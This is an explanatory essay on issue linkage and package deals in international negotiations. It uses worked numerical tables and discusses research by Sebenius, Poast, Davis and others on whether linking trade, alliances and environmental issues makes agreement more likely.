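# Issue linkage and package deals in international negotiations

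## What linking issues means

Issue linkage means making the settlement of one issue, or the enforcement or membership of an agreement on it, depend on another issue. Governments mostly negotiate one subject at a time, with fisheries in one set of talks and tariffs in another. Sometimes they link the two, and a government that would have rejected the fisheries agreement on its own signs it to get the tariff agreement. If they put both subjects into a single proposal that everyone must accept or reject as a whole, they have a package deal.

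### Two vetoes and one deal

Suppose Northland wants to fish in Southland's waters. Access would benefit Northland by 5 and harm Southland by 2, so Southland refuses. Southland wants Northland to cut a tariff on textiles, which would benefit Southland by 6 and harm Northland by 3, so Northland refuses. If they combine the two in one deal, Northland gains 2 (5 − 3) and Southland gains 4 (6 − 2), so both sign.

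Each country here judges an offer against its no-deal outcome, meaning what it gets if the talks fail. In this example that is the status quo, which counts as zero. The zone of possible agreement is the set of deals that every party with the power to refuse prefers to no deal. For fishing alone the zone is empty, and for tariffs alone it is empty too; the package creates one. Northland could also have bought its fishing rights with a side payment, which is money or another transfer to a party that would otherwise lose from a deal. If it pays Southland 3, Northland still comes out 2 ahead and Southland 1 ahead. (Finding such trades when nobody publishes their numbers is a separate problem.)

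The players with a veto can include a country's own legislature. Musgrave (2010), in *Entangling Alliances*, modelled an American president who must get a policy past both Congress and a foreign government. Each policy is a point on a line, with the foreign government's ideal at 0, Congress's at 1 and the president's at ½. On one issue the status quo is ¾, and Congress vetoes any move down. On the other it is ¼, and the foreign government vetoes any move up. Yet if the president proposes ½ on both issues at once, Congress and the foreign government each end up closer to their ideal pair of policies (a distance of about 0.71, down from 0.79). This works because Musgrave measures distance in a straight line across the two issues, so a quarter-step counts for more on the issue where a player is further from what it wants. If players added up their distances on the two issues instead, Congress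 and the foreign government would be indifferent to the package.

Adding issues can also prevent a deal. Suppose Southland also asks for airport landing rights, which are worth 1 to Southland but would leave Northland 4 worse off. The three-part package leaves Northland at −2, so Northland rejects it. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, found across a range of international cases that adding or subtracting issues can create or widen a zone of possible agreement, shrink or destroy it, or give one side a gain at the other's expense. The risk of losing a deal is one reason for delinking, which means removing a condition that tied one issue to another. Governments can also ringfence issues from the start, keeping them in separate agreements so that one can end without ending the others.

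### Three kinds of linkage

Bargaining over a package is one of three ways of linking issues that the economist Giovanni Maggi distinguished in a 2016 review. *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues* (Conconi, 2018) explains the three with examples from trade.

- Negotiation linkage is bargaining over two or more issues at once, so that governments can exchange concessions across them. In the Uruguay Round, the talks that created the World Trade Organization (WTO), they bargained over tariffs, investment rules and intellectual property together.
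- Enforcement linkage is punishing a breach on one issue by withdrawing cooperation on another, as when a country raises tariffs against a partner that has broken a pollution agreement.
- Participation linkage is using benefits or penalties on one issue to make states join an agreement on another. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, bans trade in those chemicals with countries outside it, a clause that Finus (2004) counts as linkage in a broad sense.

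The Uruguay Round also had a rule, the single undertaking, that required every member to accept all parts of the result together, or at least most of them.

A treaty can have one kind of linkage without the others. Conconi cites a study by Henrik Horn and colleagues that compared 14 trade agreements signed by the European Union (EU) with 14 signed by the United States. The EU agreements contained almost four times as many commitments on matters outside the WTO's mandate, such as labour and environmental standards, but many of these were not legally enforceable. In those cases, the EU had linked issues in negotiation but not in enforcement. Its tariff preferences for developing countries are an example of enforcement linkage without joint negotiation. The EU grants them unilaterally and can withdraw them from a country that violates the International Labour Organization's conventions on forced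 labour, which governments negotiated separately from tariffs. The same scheme also uses participation linkage, by giving extra preferences to vulnerable countries that ratify a list of human rights, labour and environmental conventions.

A treaty may be called "linked" because a package deal got governments to sign it or because linkage gives them a reason to comply afterwards, and a package that does the first may not do the second.

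### Offers and threats

A country can link two issues by offering an exchange ("I will give X if you give Y") or by making a threat ("I will take away X unless you give Y"). Both can produce identical treaties, since in either case the other country ends up with X and hands over Y.

Suppose a small country gains 5 from access to a large market and would lose 3 from the labour reform that the large country wants. If the small country has no access today, it can accept the reform in exchange for access and gain 2, or refuse and stay at zero. If it already has access and the large country threatens to end it, the small country can accept and lose 3, or refuse and lose 5. In both cases it accepts, because doing so leaves it 2 better off than refusing. But an offer leaves its no-deal outcome unchanged, whereas a threat lowers that outcome, here from 0 to −5, and accepting avoids only part of the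 loss. Comparing what the country would get if talks failed, before and after the other side proposed the link, therefore distinguishes an offer from a threat.

In *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, Tollison and Willett (1979) saw most of the well-publicized linkage proposals of their day as attempts to extend dominant bargaining or veto power from one field into others. Their own theory was about linkage for mutual gain.

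In practice people disagree about the starting point. Between 1969 and 1972 the Nixon administration obtained limits on Japanese textile exports by linking them to the return of Okinawa, a Japanese prefecture under American occupation. Compared with continued occupation, the return of Okinawa was a gain for Japan. But if Japan could already count on getting the islands back, making their return conditional on textiles was a threat. Musgrave leans towards this harsher reading and describes Japan as forced into an unpalatable deal. Which reading is right depends on what Japan had good reason to expect without the link.

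### Tactical and substantive links

Haas (1980), in *Why Collaborate?*, took up a distinction between tactical and substantive linkage that the political scientist Kenneth Oye had discussed a year earlier. A tactical link joins unrelated issues, such as textiles and Okinawa, because someone wants leverage or because a coalition needs something for each of its members. Haas cites the view that a 1970s plan to stabilize the prices of several commodities at once combined them only to hold together the Group of 77, a diverse bloc of developing countries.

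A substantive link rests on a real connection between the issues, and Haas held that the negotiators themselves must recognize it. To detect such a link, he asked how the parties had defined the items before a session, whether they were now regrouping those items under broader headings with more ambitious goals, and whether all the parties were coming to accept a core concept behind the regrouping.

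Trade and pollution are connected in this way. Conconi describes a model by the economist Brian Copeland in which a country exports goods whose production causes global pollution. Once that country has a binding free-trade agreement, it will produce and pollute more if later environmental talks fail. That makes failure worse for other countries, so the exporter can demand more in those talks. Polluting exporters therefore want the trade deal first, while importers want to negotiate both together. The two issues are linked whether or not anyone proposes linking them, and the order of negotiations changes what happens if the environmental talks fail.

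Which links are substantive is open to dispute. Haas called the package in the Law of the Sea negotiations "premature", arguing that ocean issues had little in common beyond being located on or under water. *Issue linkage in the Law of the Sea* (2011), a blog post that quotes the passage, calls this plainly wrong. Musgrave sees no reason why issues must have any intrinsic connection before governments can link them. Okinawa supports this view, at least about reaching a deal. But Haas's scheme can already classify Okinawa as a tactical link, so the objection does not refute the distinction between tactical and substantive links. That distinction probably matters more later, when one side no longer wants what it got from the swap and nothing else connects the two issues.

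### Why governments swap concessions when they could pay

Barter is clumsier than cash, which any two countries can use, because Northland needed Southland to want something that Northland could give up with little loss. Even so, Conconi notes that governments rarely use direct cash payments, and Finus found that almost no international environmental agreement provided for them.

Finus identifies several problems with paying other governments to cooperate. If compensation depends on what a policy costs, every government has a motive to misstate its costs and how much it cares about the result. Governments may also fear that paying will make them look like weak bargainers in the next negotiation. The recipient can take the money and do nothing, or the donor can fail to pay once the recipient has acted. Where several donors share the bill, each would prefer the others to cover it. Roughly 12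 to 16 percent of contributions to the Montreal Protocol's fund were outstanding each year. Governments can instead offer concessions on another issue. Finus's example is the Columbia River Treaty of 1961 between the United States and Canada, which was a bad deal for the United States on its own terms but by some accounts was accepted in return for Canadian concessions over North American defence.

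Some of these reasons also apply to barter. A government can exaggerate the pain of a tariff cut as easily as the cost of a cleaner power plant. The worry about cheating is more specific to cash, and Finus suggests partly addressing it by paying in small instalments and stopping if the other side stops performing.

Kennard, Krainin and Ramsay, in *Coasian Bargaining in World Politics*, think side payments are pervasive. After the WTO ruled in 2008 that American cotton subsidies broke its rules, for example, the United States agreed to pay Brazil $147 million a year and kept the subsidies. In the paper's model, a proposer offers a policy *x*, which is worth *v(x)* to the responder and costs the proposer *c(x)*; the responder gets *w* by refusing. Without payments, the proposer concedes just enough to prevent a refusal, so *v(x) = w* and the policy depends on *w*. With payments, the two settle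 on the policy where one more unit is worth as much to the responder as it costs the proposer, *v′(x) = c′(x)*. The responder then pays the proposer *v(x) − w*, so *w* affects only the size of the payment. This result is weaker when the proposer does not know *w*, and the option of paying can then even make failure more likely.

The disagreement is partly about definitions. Kennard and colleagues count any second policy that converts readily into money as a side payment, which includes much of what others call linkage. Transfers in kind fall between side payments and linkage. One example from debates about artificial intelligence is benefit sharing, which means deliberate efforts to widen international access to the gains from AI.

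### Why a treaty package differs from trading votes

Legislators also make package deals, by promising to vote for each other's bills. But a majority can impose the result on everyone else, so these trades can harm legislators who did not agree to them. With three voters, for example, each pair might be able to make a trade worth +1 to each trader and −3 to the third voter.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
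|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 trade | +1 | +1 | −3 |
| 2 and 3 trade | −3 | +1 | +1 |
| 1 and 3 trade | +1 | −3 | +1 |
| Total | −1 | −1 | −1 |

*The Paradox of Vote Trading* (Riker and Brams, 1973) shows that a series of trades can leave every voter worse off, even though each trade benefits the two voters who make it. *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2020) works through their example, which has three voters and six motions. Without trading, all six motions would pass and each voter would end at +2. Each trade defeats two motions, which adds 2 for each trader and takes 6 from the third voter. After three trades, all six motions have failed and every voter is at zero. The damage comes when everybody trades, but Riker and Brams still thought that occasional trading was probably beneficial.

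All three voters would have refused the combined result if it had been a single proposal and each had held a veto. Casella and Macé review a model by Odilon Câmara and Jon Eguia in which an agenda setter can get a similar result passed. There are three issues, each worth +3 to one voter and −2 to each of the other two. A single bundle of all three gives every voter −1, so all three vote no. But the agenda setter can cut each issue in half and write three bills, each combining halves of two different issues. Each bill gives two voters +0.5 and the third −2, so it passes two to one. Together, the three bills enact the whole bundle that the voters unanimously rejected.

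States negotiating a treaty are normally safer because none of them has to sign. Many international bodies also decide by consensus, meaning that a decision passes only if no member present formally objects. But this protection depends on each state being able to refuse the whole package. Uslaner and Davis (1975), in a follow-up to Riker and Brams, found that the vote-trading paradox can occur even under a unanimity rule when members trade votes motion by motion. A government that gives up its vetoes in separate bargains may never get to judge the combined result.

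The veto has its own drawback, since it permits hostage-taking, in which a country blocks a decision it could accept in order to extract a concession on something else. It also doesn't protect countries outside the talks. In a model by Nuno Limão that Conconi summarizes, a large country cuts its tariffs for a small neighbour in return for better labour or environmental standards. The higher the large country's tariffs on everybody else, the more the cut is worth to the neighbour and the more the large country can ask in exchange. It therefore has a reason to raise those tariffs, and countries with no say in the package bear part of the burden.

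## Finding issues that can be traded

The swap between Northland and Southland was easy to spot because the example supplied both countries' gains and losses. Real negotiators start with less. They know roughly what their own government wants, they guess at what the others want, and they have some freedom over what goes on the agenda. A workable procedure has five steps:

1. List the issues, including ones that other ministries are negotiating elsewhere.
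2. For each party, estimate what settling each issue would gain or cost it, compared with its no-deal outcome.
3. Look for issues that matter much more to one party than to another.
4. Add or drop issues until every party comes out ahead in total.
5. Check every party whose consent the deal needs, including legislatures that must ratify it.

### A worked table

Suppose countries A and B have three issues between them.

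| | A | B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | +8 | −3 | +5 |
| Issue 2 | −4 | +7 | +3 |
| Issue 3 | +1 | −6 | −5 |
| Package of issues 1 and 2 | +4 | +4 | +8 |
| Package of all three | +5 | −2 | +3 |

Party B refuses issue 1 on its own and Party A refuses issue 2 on its own, but each gains 4 from a deal that covers both. If A then insists on adding issue 3, B loses 2 overall and the deal fails.

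A could make the larger package acceptable to B by paying B 3, which would leave A with 2 and B with 1. But both would do better by dropping issue 3, which would leave them with 4 each. B loses more from issue 3 than A gains, so no payment can make it worth including. If A and B can pay each other freely, they should include only the issues with a positive combined total. If they can't, the package must have a positive total in each party's column.

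The test in step 3 doesn't require A and B to measure value in the same units. Suppose they can settle issues partially, with gains and losses in proportion. If A gets all of issue 1, B needs 3/7 of what it wants on issue 2 to break even, and A would be willing to give all of it. More generally, some partial swap works whenever (A's gain ÷ A's loss) × (B's gain ÷ B's loss) is greater than 1. Here the product is (8 ÷ 4) × (7 ÷ 3), or about 4.7. Each ratio compares a country's gain only with its own loss, so A's points don't have to be comparable with B's.

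Differences in priority also help when each issue could be settled alone. Suppose A and B are dividing two fish stocks. All the cod is worth 6 to A and 4 to B, while all the herring is worth 4 to A and 6 to B. If they split each stock in half, each gets 5. If A takes all the cod and B takes all the herring, each gets 6.

If a third country, C, can veto the package of issues 1 and 2 and loses 1 on issue 2, it will block a deal worth 8 to A and B. Dropping issue 3 resolved B's objection to it, but dropping issue 2 would return B to −3. Compensating C works better. If A and B each give C 1, they keep 3 each and C gains 1 overall. They could also add a fourth issue on which C gains at least as much as it loses on issue 2. Finally, A and B could exclude C by signing a two-country treaty that doesn't need its consent. C would still lose 1, and the treaty would not work if issue 2 depends on something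 C controls, such as a strait or a pipeline.

C may also hold out for much more than 1, since A and B would rather give C most of their 8 than lose all of it.

However, an extra party can sometimes make a deal possible. Sebenius gives the example of a business with uncertain profits whose owner minds risk less than the only buyer does. Suppose the business will be worth 100 on average, but the risk makes it worth only 90 to the owner and 80 to the buyer, so they cannot agree on a price. In Sebenius's model, the discount for risk grows with the square of the share a person holds. If the buyer splits the purchase equally with two identical partners, each of the three has a discount of about 2.2, a ninth of the buyer's original 20. Their combined discount is about 6.7, so they can pay up to 93.3, which is more than the 90 the owner needs.

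### Where the numbers come from

The figures in a table for a real negotiation are judgments. The head of a delegation judges that one package is better than another, or that a concession on fishing is worth making in return for progress on tariffs. Sebenius notes that anyone making such judgments is implicitly using multi-attribute value theory, a method for comparing options that differ in several respects at once. In its simplest form, an analyst scores each possible settlement of an issue, not necessarily in money, then weights the issues by importance and adds up the results. Analysts have used such methods on the Panama Canal negotiations, on talks over American bases in the Philippines and on safety standards for oil tankers.

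Adding up scores assumes that the value of settling one issue does not depend on how the others are settled, which is often false. For instance, landing rights are worth more to a country that has also won visa-free travel. Sebenius notes that unforeseen interrelationships can upset an analysis of adding issues, as can unintended complexity, organizational problems, transaction costs and the amount of information needed. The values can also change after the agreement is signed.

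### When an added issue helps only one side

The table shows two of the effects Sebenius found. Adding issue 2 to issue 1 creates a zone of possible agreement, and adding issue 3 destroys it. In the third effect, one side gains at the other's expense.

Suppose A adds a demand that is worth 2 to A and reduces B's gain by 3. The package of issues 1 and 2 gave each side 4. With the demand added, it gives A 6 and B 1. B may still sign, since it prefers this to no deal. But B would rather sign without the new demand, and A would still gain 4 if it dropped the demand. A gets 6 only if B believes that A would reject the original package and lose those 4, which is why Sebenius connects one-sided gains with the use of power.

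Even if every party prefers a package to no deal, that does not justify every issue in it. Negotiators can consider removing each issue in turn and see who would object. If every party would still be better off than with no deal, and those who lose from the removal would lose less than the others gain, the issue is probably there because some party had the leverage to insist on it.

### Linkage in place of cash

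Tollison and Willett drew their theory of mutual gain from the economics of exchange. It starts from agreements that would produce a gain overall but leave one country worse off. Where side payments are unavailable, governments can combine issues that favor different countries, so that the package is acceptable to everyone.

Issues 1 and 2 fit this description. Each has a positive total, so the two countries could settle them separately with cash. A could pay B anything between 3 and 8 for issue 1, and B could pay A anything between 4 and 7 for issue 2. Linking the issues lets the countries realize these gains without cash payments.

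Linkage is less precise than cash, though, because issues rarely come in the right sizes and part of the gain can be lost in making up the difference. Suppose issue 2 is unavailable and the only concession A can offer would leave A 4 points worse off and B 3.5 points better off. This wastes half a point, and two countries with access to cash would never agree to it. Without cash, both would prefer combining it with issue 1 to having no deal, since A would gain 4 points and B would gain 0.5. If A could instead pay B the equivalent of 4 points in cash, A would still gain 4 and B would gain 1.

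*Trade and Environment*, a 1997 simulation study, used a numerical model of the world economy to compare bargaining between developed and developing countries over trade policy alone with bargaining that also covered domestic environmental policies. In the linked negotiations, developing countries could offer better environmental management in exchange for limits on richer countries' trade policies. Adding the environment produced joint gains, although developing countries at the time were reluctant to negotiate on it at the WTO. Linkage did less well when compared with cash side payments. A simulation can show that a mutually beneficial exchange exists under the model's assumptions, but statistical tests are needed to determine whether linked offers make real governments more likely to agree.

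Tollison and Willett also warned that linkage becomes harder to negotiate when there are many parties, or many interests represented within each party. Part of the reason is that the table needs a column for each party whose consent the deal requires. Two countries and two issues require four estimates, while 160 countries and 20 issues require 3,200, not counting the ministries and industries inside each country. The total in each added column must also be positive.

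### The cost of a longer agenda

Even two countries can find a long agenda hard to handle. Horn and Mavroidis (2014), in *Multilateral environmental agreements in the WTO*, asked why governments have kept their trade and environmental obligations in separate bodies of law that are not explicitly connected. Part of their answer is the cost of negotiating and writing a joint contract. If two issues have four possible settlements each, negotiators who treat them separately have eight options to consider, while those who treat them jointly have sixteen combinations. With five such issues, there are 20 separate options but 1,024 combinations (4⁵).

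Negotiators can avoid examining all 1,024 combinations by letting specialists narrow each issue to one or two disputed points, then trading those at the end. This saves effort, but the specialists may rule out a concession that would have been useful in a later exchange. A fisheries team that reaches a compromise on quotas has no reason to know that the other side would have made large tariff concessions for a few more tonnes of cod.

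Conconi thinks transaction costs can explain why linkage is more common in regional trade agreements than in worldwide ones. In a database of 279 preferential trade agreements compiled by Claudia Hofmann and colleagues, more than a third contained legally enforceable provisions on matters outside the WTO's mandate. This fits the explanation, but it doesn't show that having fewer parties makes linkage easier, because countries that choose each other as regional partners may also agree more to begin with.

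### Hidden priorities

Steps 2 and 3 need information that the parties have reasons to distort. B loses 3 on issue 1, but if B can convince A that the loss is 6, B's total gain appears to be only 1 and it can ask for more. A has the same incentive to exaggerate its loss on issue 2. If B claims to lose 8 and A claims to lose 9, the package appears to leave both of them at −1. If they believe each other's claims, they will abandon a deal worth 4 to each.

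A can learn more about B's priorities by offering two packages that A values equally, one more generous on fishing and the other on tariffs, and seeing which one B prefers. B does not have to put a number on those priorities. A cautious B may still choose the package that makes its real interests harder to infer, particularly if the talks will continue for years.

Negotiating over several issues may also make plain statements more believable. *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2010) models a negotiation in which one state makes demands, a target state decides what to concede, and the first state then decides whether to go to war. The last step can also represent accepting or rejecting an agreement, so the model applies to treaty talks too. The first state loses nothing by making a statement. When only one issue divides the two states, its statements cannot make the target more likely to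 concede, because a state willing to settle for less has good reason to sound just as determined.

Two issues can change this. In Trager's example, each state's payoff is 50 if it gets everything it wants peacefully and 20 if there is a war. Losing an unimportant issue lowers either state's payoff by 5. Losing an important one lowers the target's payoff by 15 and the demanding state's by 35, which is enough to make the demanding state fight. Each state thinks there is a 60% chance that the other considers any given issue important.

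If a demanding state cares only about issue 1 and says so, the target believes it and concedes that issue alone, leaving the demanding state with 50 − 5 = 45. If it instead claims to care about both issues, the target concedes both unless both are important to it, so the bluff succeeds 64% of the time and leads to war 36% of the time. The expected result is 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 20 = 39.2. Honesty gives the better result because the bluff risks a war over issue 1 to gain something worth only 5. The target can therefore believe the honest statement, and its estimate of the chance that the other state will fight over issue 1 rises from 60% to 100%.

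The claim to care about both issues is less reliable, since states that care about neither also make it. But states that care about only one no longer claim to care about both. The target therefore raises its estimate of the probability that the demanding state really will fight unless it gets both, from 36% to 69%.

The example works only if the target is reasonably likely to stand firm. If the target gave in to a demand for both issues more than five times in six, bluffing would yield more than 45 and the honest statement would no longer be credible. Trager also found that another equilibrium always exists in which talk conveys nothing. James Morrow made a related argument that the other side may read an offer to link issues as a sign of weakness. If both sides expect that reading, neither makes such offers, and they never find out whether the expectation was wrong.

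Trager illustrates the mechanism with cases such as Kennedy's firmness over Berlin and willingness to compromise on Laos. These cases show how the reasoning could work but do not test it against other explanations of what Soviet leaders believed. The model also treats each issue as either important or unimportant, so states looking for a trade can reveal which issues they care about but not how much they would lose by conceding. B might honestly tell A that tariffs matter more to it than fishing and still demand twice what it would accept for a concession on fishing.

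### Who can lose from a good trade

A package can leave both sides better off even if one of them would have gained more from negotiating the issues in a different order. In the model in *Trade and environment* (Copeland 2000, a separate paper from the simulation study), polluting exporters therefore want the trade deal first, while importers want to negotiate trade and the environment together. An invented example shows how the order changes each side's gains.

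Suppose an environmental agreement would be worth a combined 10 to two countries, an exporter and an importer, which split equally any gain over their no-deal outcomes. If failure would leave both at zero, each gets 5. But if they have already committed to free trade, the exporter will produce and pollute more if the environmental talks fail, which leaves it at +2 and the importer at −4. Agreement now improves on their combined no-deal outcome of −2 by 12. Each country adds 6 to its own no-deal outcome, so the exporter ends at 8 and the importer at 2.

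| | Exporter | Importer |
|---|---|---|
| No environmental deal, before free trade | 0 | 0 |
| Environmental deal, before free trade | 5 | 5 |
| No environmental deal, after free trade | +2 | −4 |
| Environmental deal, after free trade | 8 | 2 |

The environmental agreement is worth 10 in both cases, but the order of negotiation shifts 3 from the importer to the exporter. These figures leave out the gains from free trade itself. An importer that negotiates trade and pollution together can still withhold the trade deal until pollution is settled. A government about to settle one issue separately should therefore estimate what will happen on the remaining issues if the later talks fail.

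Copeland found a different problem when pollution is purely local. If two governments free trade without agreeing on environmental policy, each then sets its pollution rules strategically against the other. The trade talks are therefore unlikely to reach an outcome where neither country could gain without harming the other, and leaving out the environment may hurt both.

A package can also hurt people in a country whose government counts it as a gain. The +8 in A's column reflects what A's government decides to count, and some groups have more influence over that than others. Conconi describes a study she co-wrote of firms that lobbied on American free-trade agreements. The firms favoured the agreement in 99.25% of cases, and they were larger than firms that did not lobby. The drug company GlaxoSmithKline, for example, spent $2.12 million in the first quarter of 2012 lobbying on the Trans-Pacific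 Partnership, a planned trade agreement among Pacific countries, including its intellectual property provisions. The text later included several provisions that favour drug manufacturers. This is suggestive at best, and Conconi says there is no systematic evidence on whether the non-trade parts of such agreements reflect the interests of large corporations. She also notes that firms with operations in many countries can help governments take account of effects beyond their borders.

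Countries outside the deal have the least protection, because the table has no column for them and they cannot veto the deal. In Nuno Limão's 2007 model, a large country cuts tariffs for a neighbour in exchange for better standards. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the large country charges 10% on textiles from everywhere. Exempting the neighbour would give its exporters a 10-point advantage over competitors from other countries. If the general tariff were 15%, the advantage would be 15 points, and the large country could ask for stricter standards in return. Exporters in a third country would pay the extra 5 points, although their government had no part in the bargain.

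This can happen without the large country raising a tariff. It may become less willing to lower tariffs in later worldwide talks, since every general cut reduces the value of the exemption it has traded to its neighbour. Limão's title asks whether such agreements are a "stumbling block" for multilateral liberalization. Countries left out of the agreement are in the same position as C in the table after A and B have excluded it. To find out whether a package produces an overall gain, someone has to estimate C's losses too, and neither A nor B has much reason to do so.

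## How much linkage raises the chance of agreement

A government that has found a possible trade still has to decide whether to propose it. Linking the issues will require the government to make a concession and may complicate talks that were going well, so it would like to know how much the link raises the chance of a deal.

Measuring how much linkage raises the chance of agreement requires records of failed negotiations, which are hard to find. When the Obama administration was trying to close the prison at Guantánamo Bay, it told Slovenia to take a detainee if Slovenia wanted a meeting with the president. The exchange never happened. Poast (2013), in *Issue linkage and international cooperation*, could describe the offer only because diplomatic cables later became public, and most failed talks leave less evidence. A researcher who collects only signed treaties has a dataset in which every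 negotiation succeeded, with or without linkage, and cannot use it to estimate the chance of agreement.

Governments also choose when to offer a link. Suppose that, without one, easy talks succeed 80% of the time and hard talks 40%.

| True effect of a link | Where diplomats use it | Success with a link | Success without | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Easy talks only | 80% | 40% | +40 points |
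| +20 points | Hard talks only | 60% | 80% | −20 points |

Selection bias can make a worthless link look valuable or a useful one look harmful. The political scientist George Downs and colleagues suspected that states add issues to a treaty mainly when they would probably have agreed on the original issue anyway, which would make linkage look better than it is.

### Alliance talks in Europe

In *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, Poast (2012) searched diplomatic histories, such as A. J. P. Taylor's *The Struggle for Mastery in Europe*, for military alliance talks that had ended without a treaty. Adding these to an existing database of alliance treaties gave 308 negotiations between 1815 and 1945 that involved at least one European power. Of these, 127 (41%) had failed.

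Governments usually negotiate trade separately from alliances, so if trade comes up in alliance talks, someone has probably linked the two on purpose. Poast counted successful talks as linked if the treaty contained a trade provision, and failed talks as linked if the histories recorded any offer of trade cooperation. In 1816, for instance, Spain asked Britain for help against rebellions in the Spanish colonies. Britain would help only if Spain opened those colonies to trade, and Spain refused.

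To deal with selection, Poast used matching, comparing negotiations that included a trade offer with similar ones that did not. In the 2013 paper, which covers 1860 to 1945, Poast matched talks on the size of the smallest army involved, the number of states and the share that were democracies. Poast also accounted for whether the states were neighbours, whether they had negotiated as a group before, whether there was a major crisis and what type of alliance they were discussing. The paper estimates that a trade offer raised the probability of agreement by 36 percentage points. Poast's dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, gives the same figure.

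That figure is probably too high. A trade provision in a signed treaty is hard to miss, but historians may not have mentioned every trade offer made in talks that failed. Suppose the records show ten offers, and eight of them led to an alliance. The success rate appears to be 80%. If historians left out five more offers, all made in failed talks, the true rate is 8 out of 15, or 53%.

Poast therefore calculated the range of effects that would be consistent with the data if some offers had gone unrecorded. Such a range can be too wide to be useful unless the analyst makes assumptions about the missing offers. Mebane and Poast (2017), in *Causal Inference without Ignorability*, developed ways to examine how much the result depends on those assumptions. Under assumptions that Poast considers minimal, the largest possible effect is 23 points, well below the original estimate.

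The estimate also rests on few offers. Only 20 of the 308 negotiations included an economic offer, 12 of trade and 8 of aid. If ten of the trade offers came after 1860, a different outcome in one of those talks would change their success rate by 10 percentage points.

Matching also cannot correct for unmeasured differences. In his later book *Arguing about Alliances*, Poast traces failed talks to incompatible war plans and to attractive alternatives outside the deal. The 2013 list of matching variables includes neither. If governments tended to offer trade once their generals had agreed on a plan, some of the apparent effect of the offer was due to the plan.

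The 2013 paper found the reverse for 1815 to 1859, when a trade offer lowered the probability of agreement by 51 percentage points. Poast had expected trade offers to do worse in this period. Free-trade agreements became an accepted part of European diplomacy only after Britain and France signed one in 1860, and before then many people on the continent suspected Britain's motives for promoting free trade. Poast advises great caution about this result because the sample is so small. The result is consistent with the idea that a link helps only when the other side wants what it adds, but a few unusual cases could also have produced it.

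### Whether linked alliances held

Linkage is also supposed to make governments keep an agreement. Poast (2013), in *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?*, tested this on buffer states, which lie between two rivals that are at war or recently were. Poland between the world wars is a standard example. Buffer states are unusually likely to be invaded, so their allies have more reason than most allies to back out.

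Buffer states whose alliances contained trade provisions did better than those in other alliances or in none. Their allies committed fewer opportunistic violations, third parties attacked them less often, and they more often avoided invasion and occupation. Poast concludes that if trade provisions help in such a difficult case, they should improve compliance in nearly any context.

But governments may have added trade provisions mainly to alliances they already meant to keep. Brett Ashley Leeds and colleagues found that allies failed to meet their obligations only 25% of the time, and Poast suggests that this is partly because states are selective about whom they sign with. The same selectiveness could explain why the linked alliances held. It is also unclear whether fear of losing the trade agreement kept allies loyal, because a country that trades with a buffer state has other reasons for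 not wanting a rival to conquer that state.

### Winning approval at home

In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game, in which leaders bargain with each other and also with the legislators, ministries and interest groups at home whose approval they need. A package can succeed by changing the balance of support at home. At the 1978 Bonn economic summit, one of Putnam's cases, the United States promised to let its oil prices rise to world levels, while West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies. Some officials in each government already wanted the policy their own country promised, and the other side's promise helped them get it approved.

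Lee gives an example in *Organizing for Issue Linkage* that can be put into numbers. Suppose 45 of 100 legislators favour a trade agreement, and 12 of the 55 opponents would accept it if the other country protected an important forest. With a forest clause, the agreement gets 57 votes and passes. But if the clause drives away eight of the original supporters, the agreement gets only 49 votes and fails.

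In *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions*, Davis (2001) tested this idea on American efforts to open farm markets in Japan and the EU between 1970 and 1999. Farmers in both places fought hard against imports. Manufacturers had little reason to oppose the farmers in talks that covered only beef, but they would if their own access to foreign markets depended on a deal that included beef.

Each of Davis's cases is a negotiation over one product or product group, which ended in no, minor or major liberalization. Davis scored the strength of the link between agriculture and other sectors from 0 to 3:

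- 0: The talks covered agriculture alone.
- 1: The talks covered several sectors but tied them together loosely, as in the regional forum Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC).
- 2: The case belonged to the Tokyo Round, the worldwide trade talks of the 1970s, from which governments could accept some agreements and reject others.
- 3: The case belonged to the Uruguay Round, with its single undertaking, or to a legal complaint that covered both farm and industrial goods.

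Davis then estimated how the probability of major liberalization changes when one factor goes from its lowest to its highest value and the others stay at their averages.

| Change in the negotiation | Japan | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Link, from 0 to 3 | +70 points | +41 points |
| Ruling that the policy broke trade rules | +66 points | No clear effect |
| Legal consultations before any ruling | No clear effect | +24 points |
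| American threat, from none to the strongest | +38 points | No clear effect |

The estimates for linkage are imprecise, with 95% ranges of 45 to 86 points for Japan and 16 to 62 for the EU. Still, business lobbying in Japan fits the explanation. When a 1991 draft linked all parts of the Uruguay Round, Japan's export association endorsed it at once and urged the government to be more flexible on agriculture. In the 1998 APEC talks, where each country could open each sector at its own pace, Japanese business said little about fish and the government made no concessions. The later published article, *International Institutions and Issue Linkage* (Davis 2004), also used case studies to trace how linkage changed lobbying.

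Poast objects that Davis used the institutional setting as a proxy for linkage and did not observe whether anyone made a linked offer. This matters because much of the evidence for strong links comes from the Uruguay Round, which accounts for about 21 of the Japanese cases and 26 of the European ones. These count as separate cases, but they shared a deadline and many of the same negotiators. If something else about that round encouraged liberalization, the estimated effect of linkage may include its influence.

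The estimated effect also depends on which other variables are in the model. When the model for Japan uses legal consultations instead of legal rulings, the coefficient on linkage drops from 0.72 to 0.33 but remains statistically significant. Davis's 70 points can't be compared directly with Poast's 36, because Davis measured how far a government opened a market and Poast measured whether talks produced a treaty.

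### Links that fail to win support

Since the 1990s, American trade agreements have contained environmental clauses, partly to win over environmentalists. Many environmental groups have opposed the agreements anyway. Lee collected the positions of 32 American groups from 2002 to 2023 and found that those with extensive ties to intergovernmental environmental organizations tended to support linking environmental rules to trade, while those without such ties tended to oppose it. The groups disagreed about the same agreements, which let governments enforce the environmental clauses through the same procedures as the trade rules.

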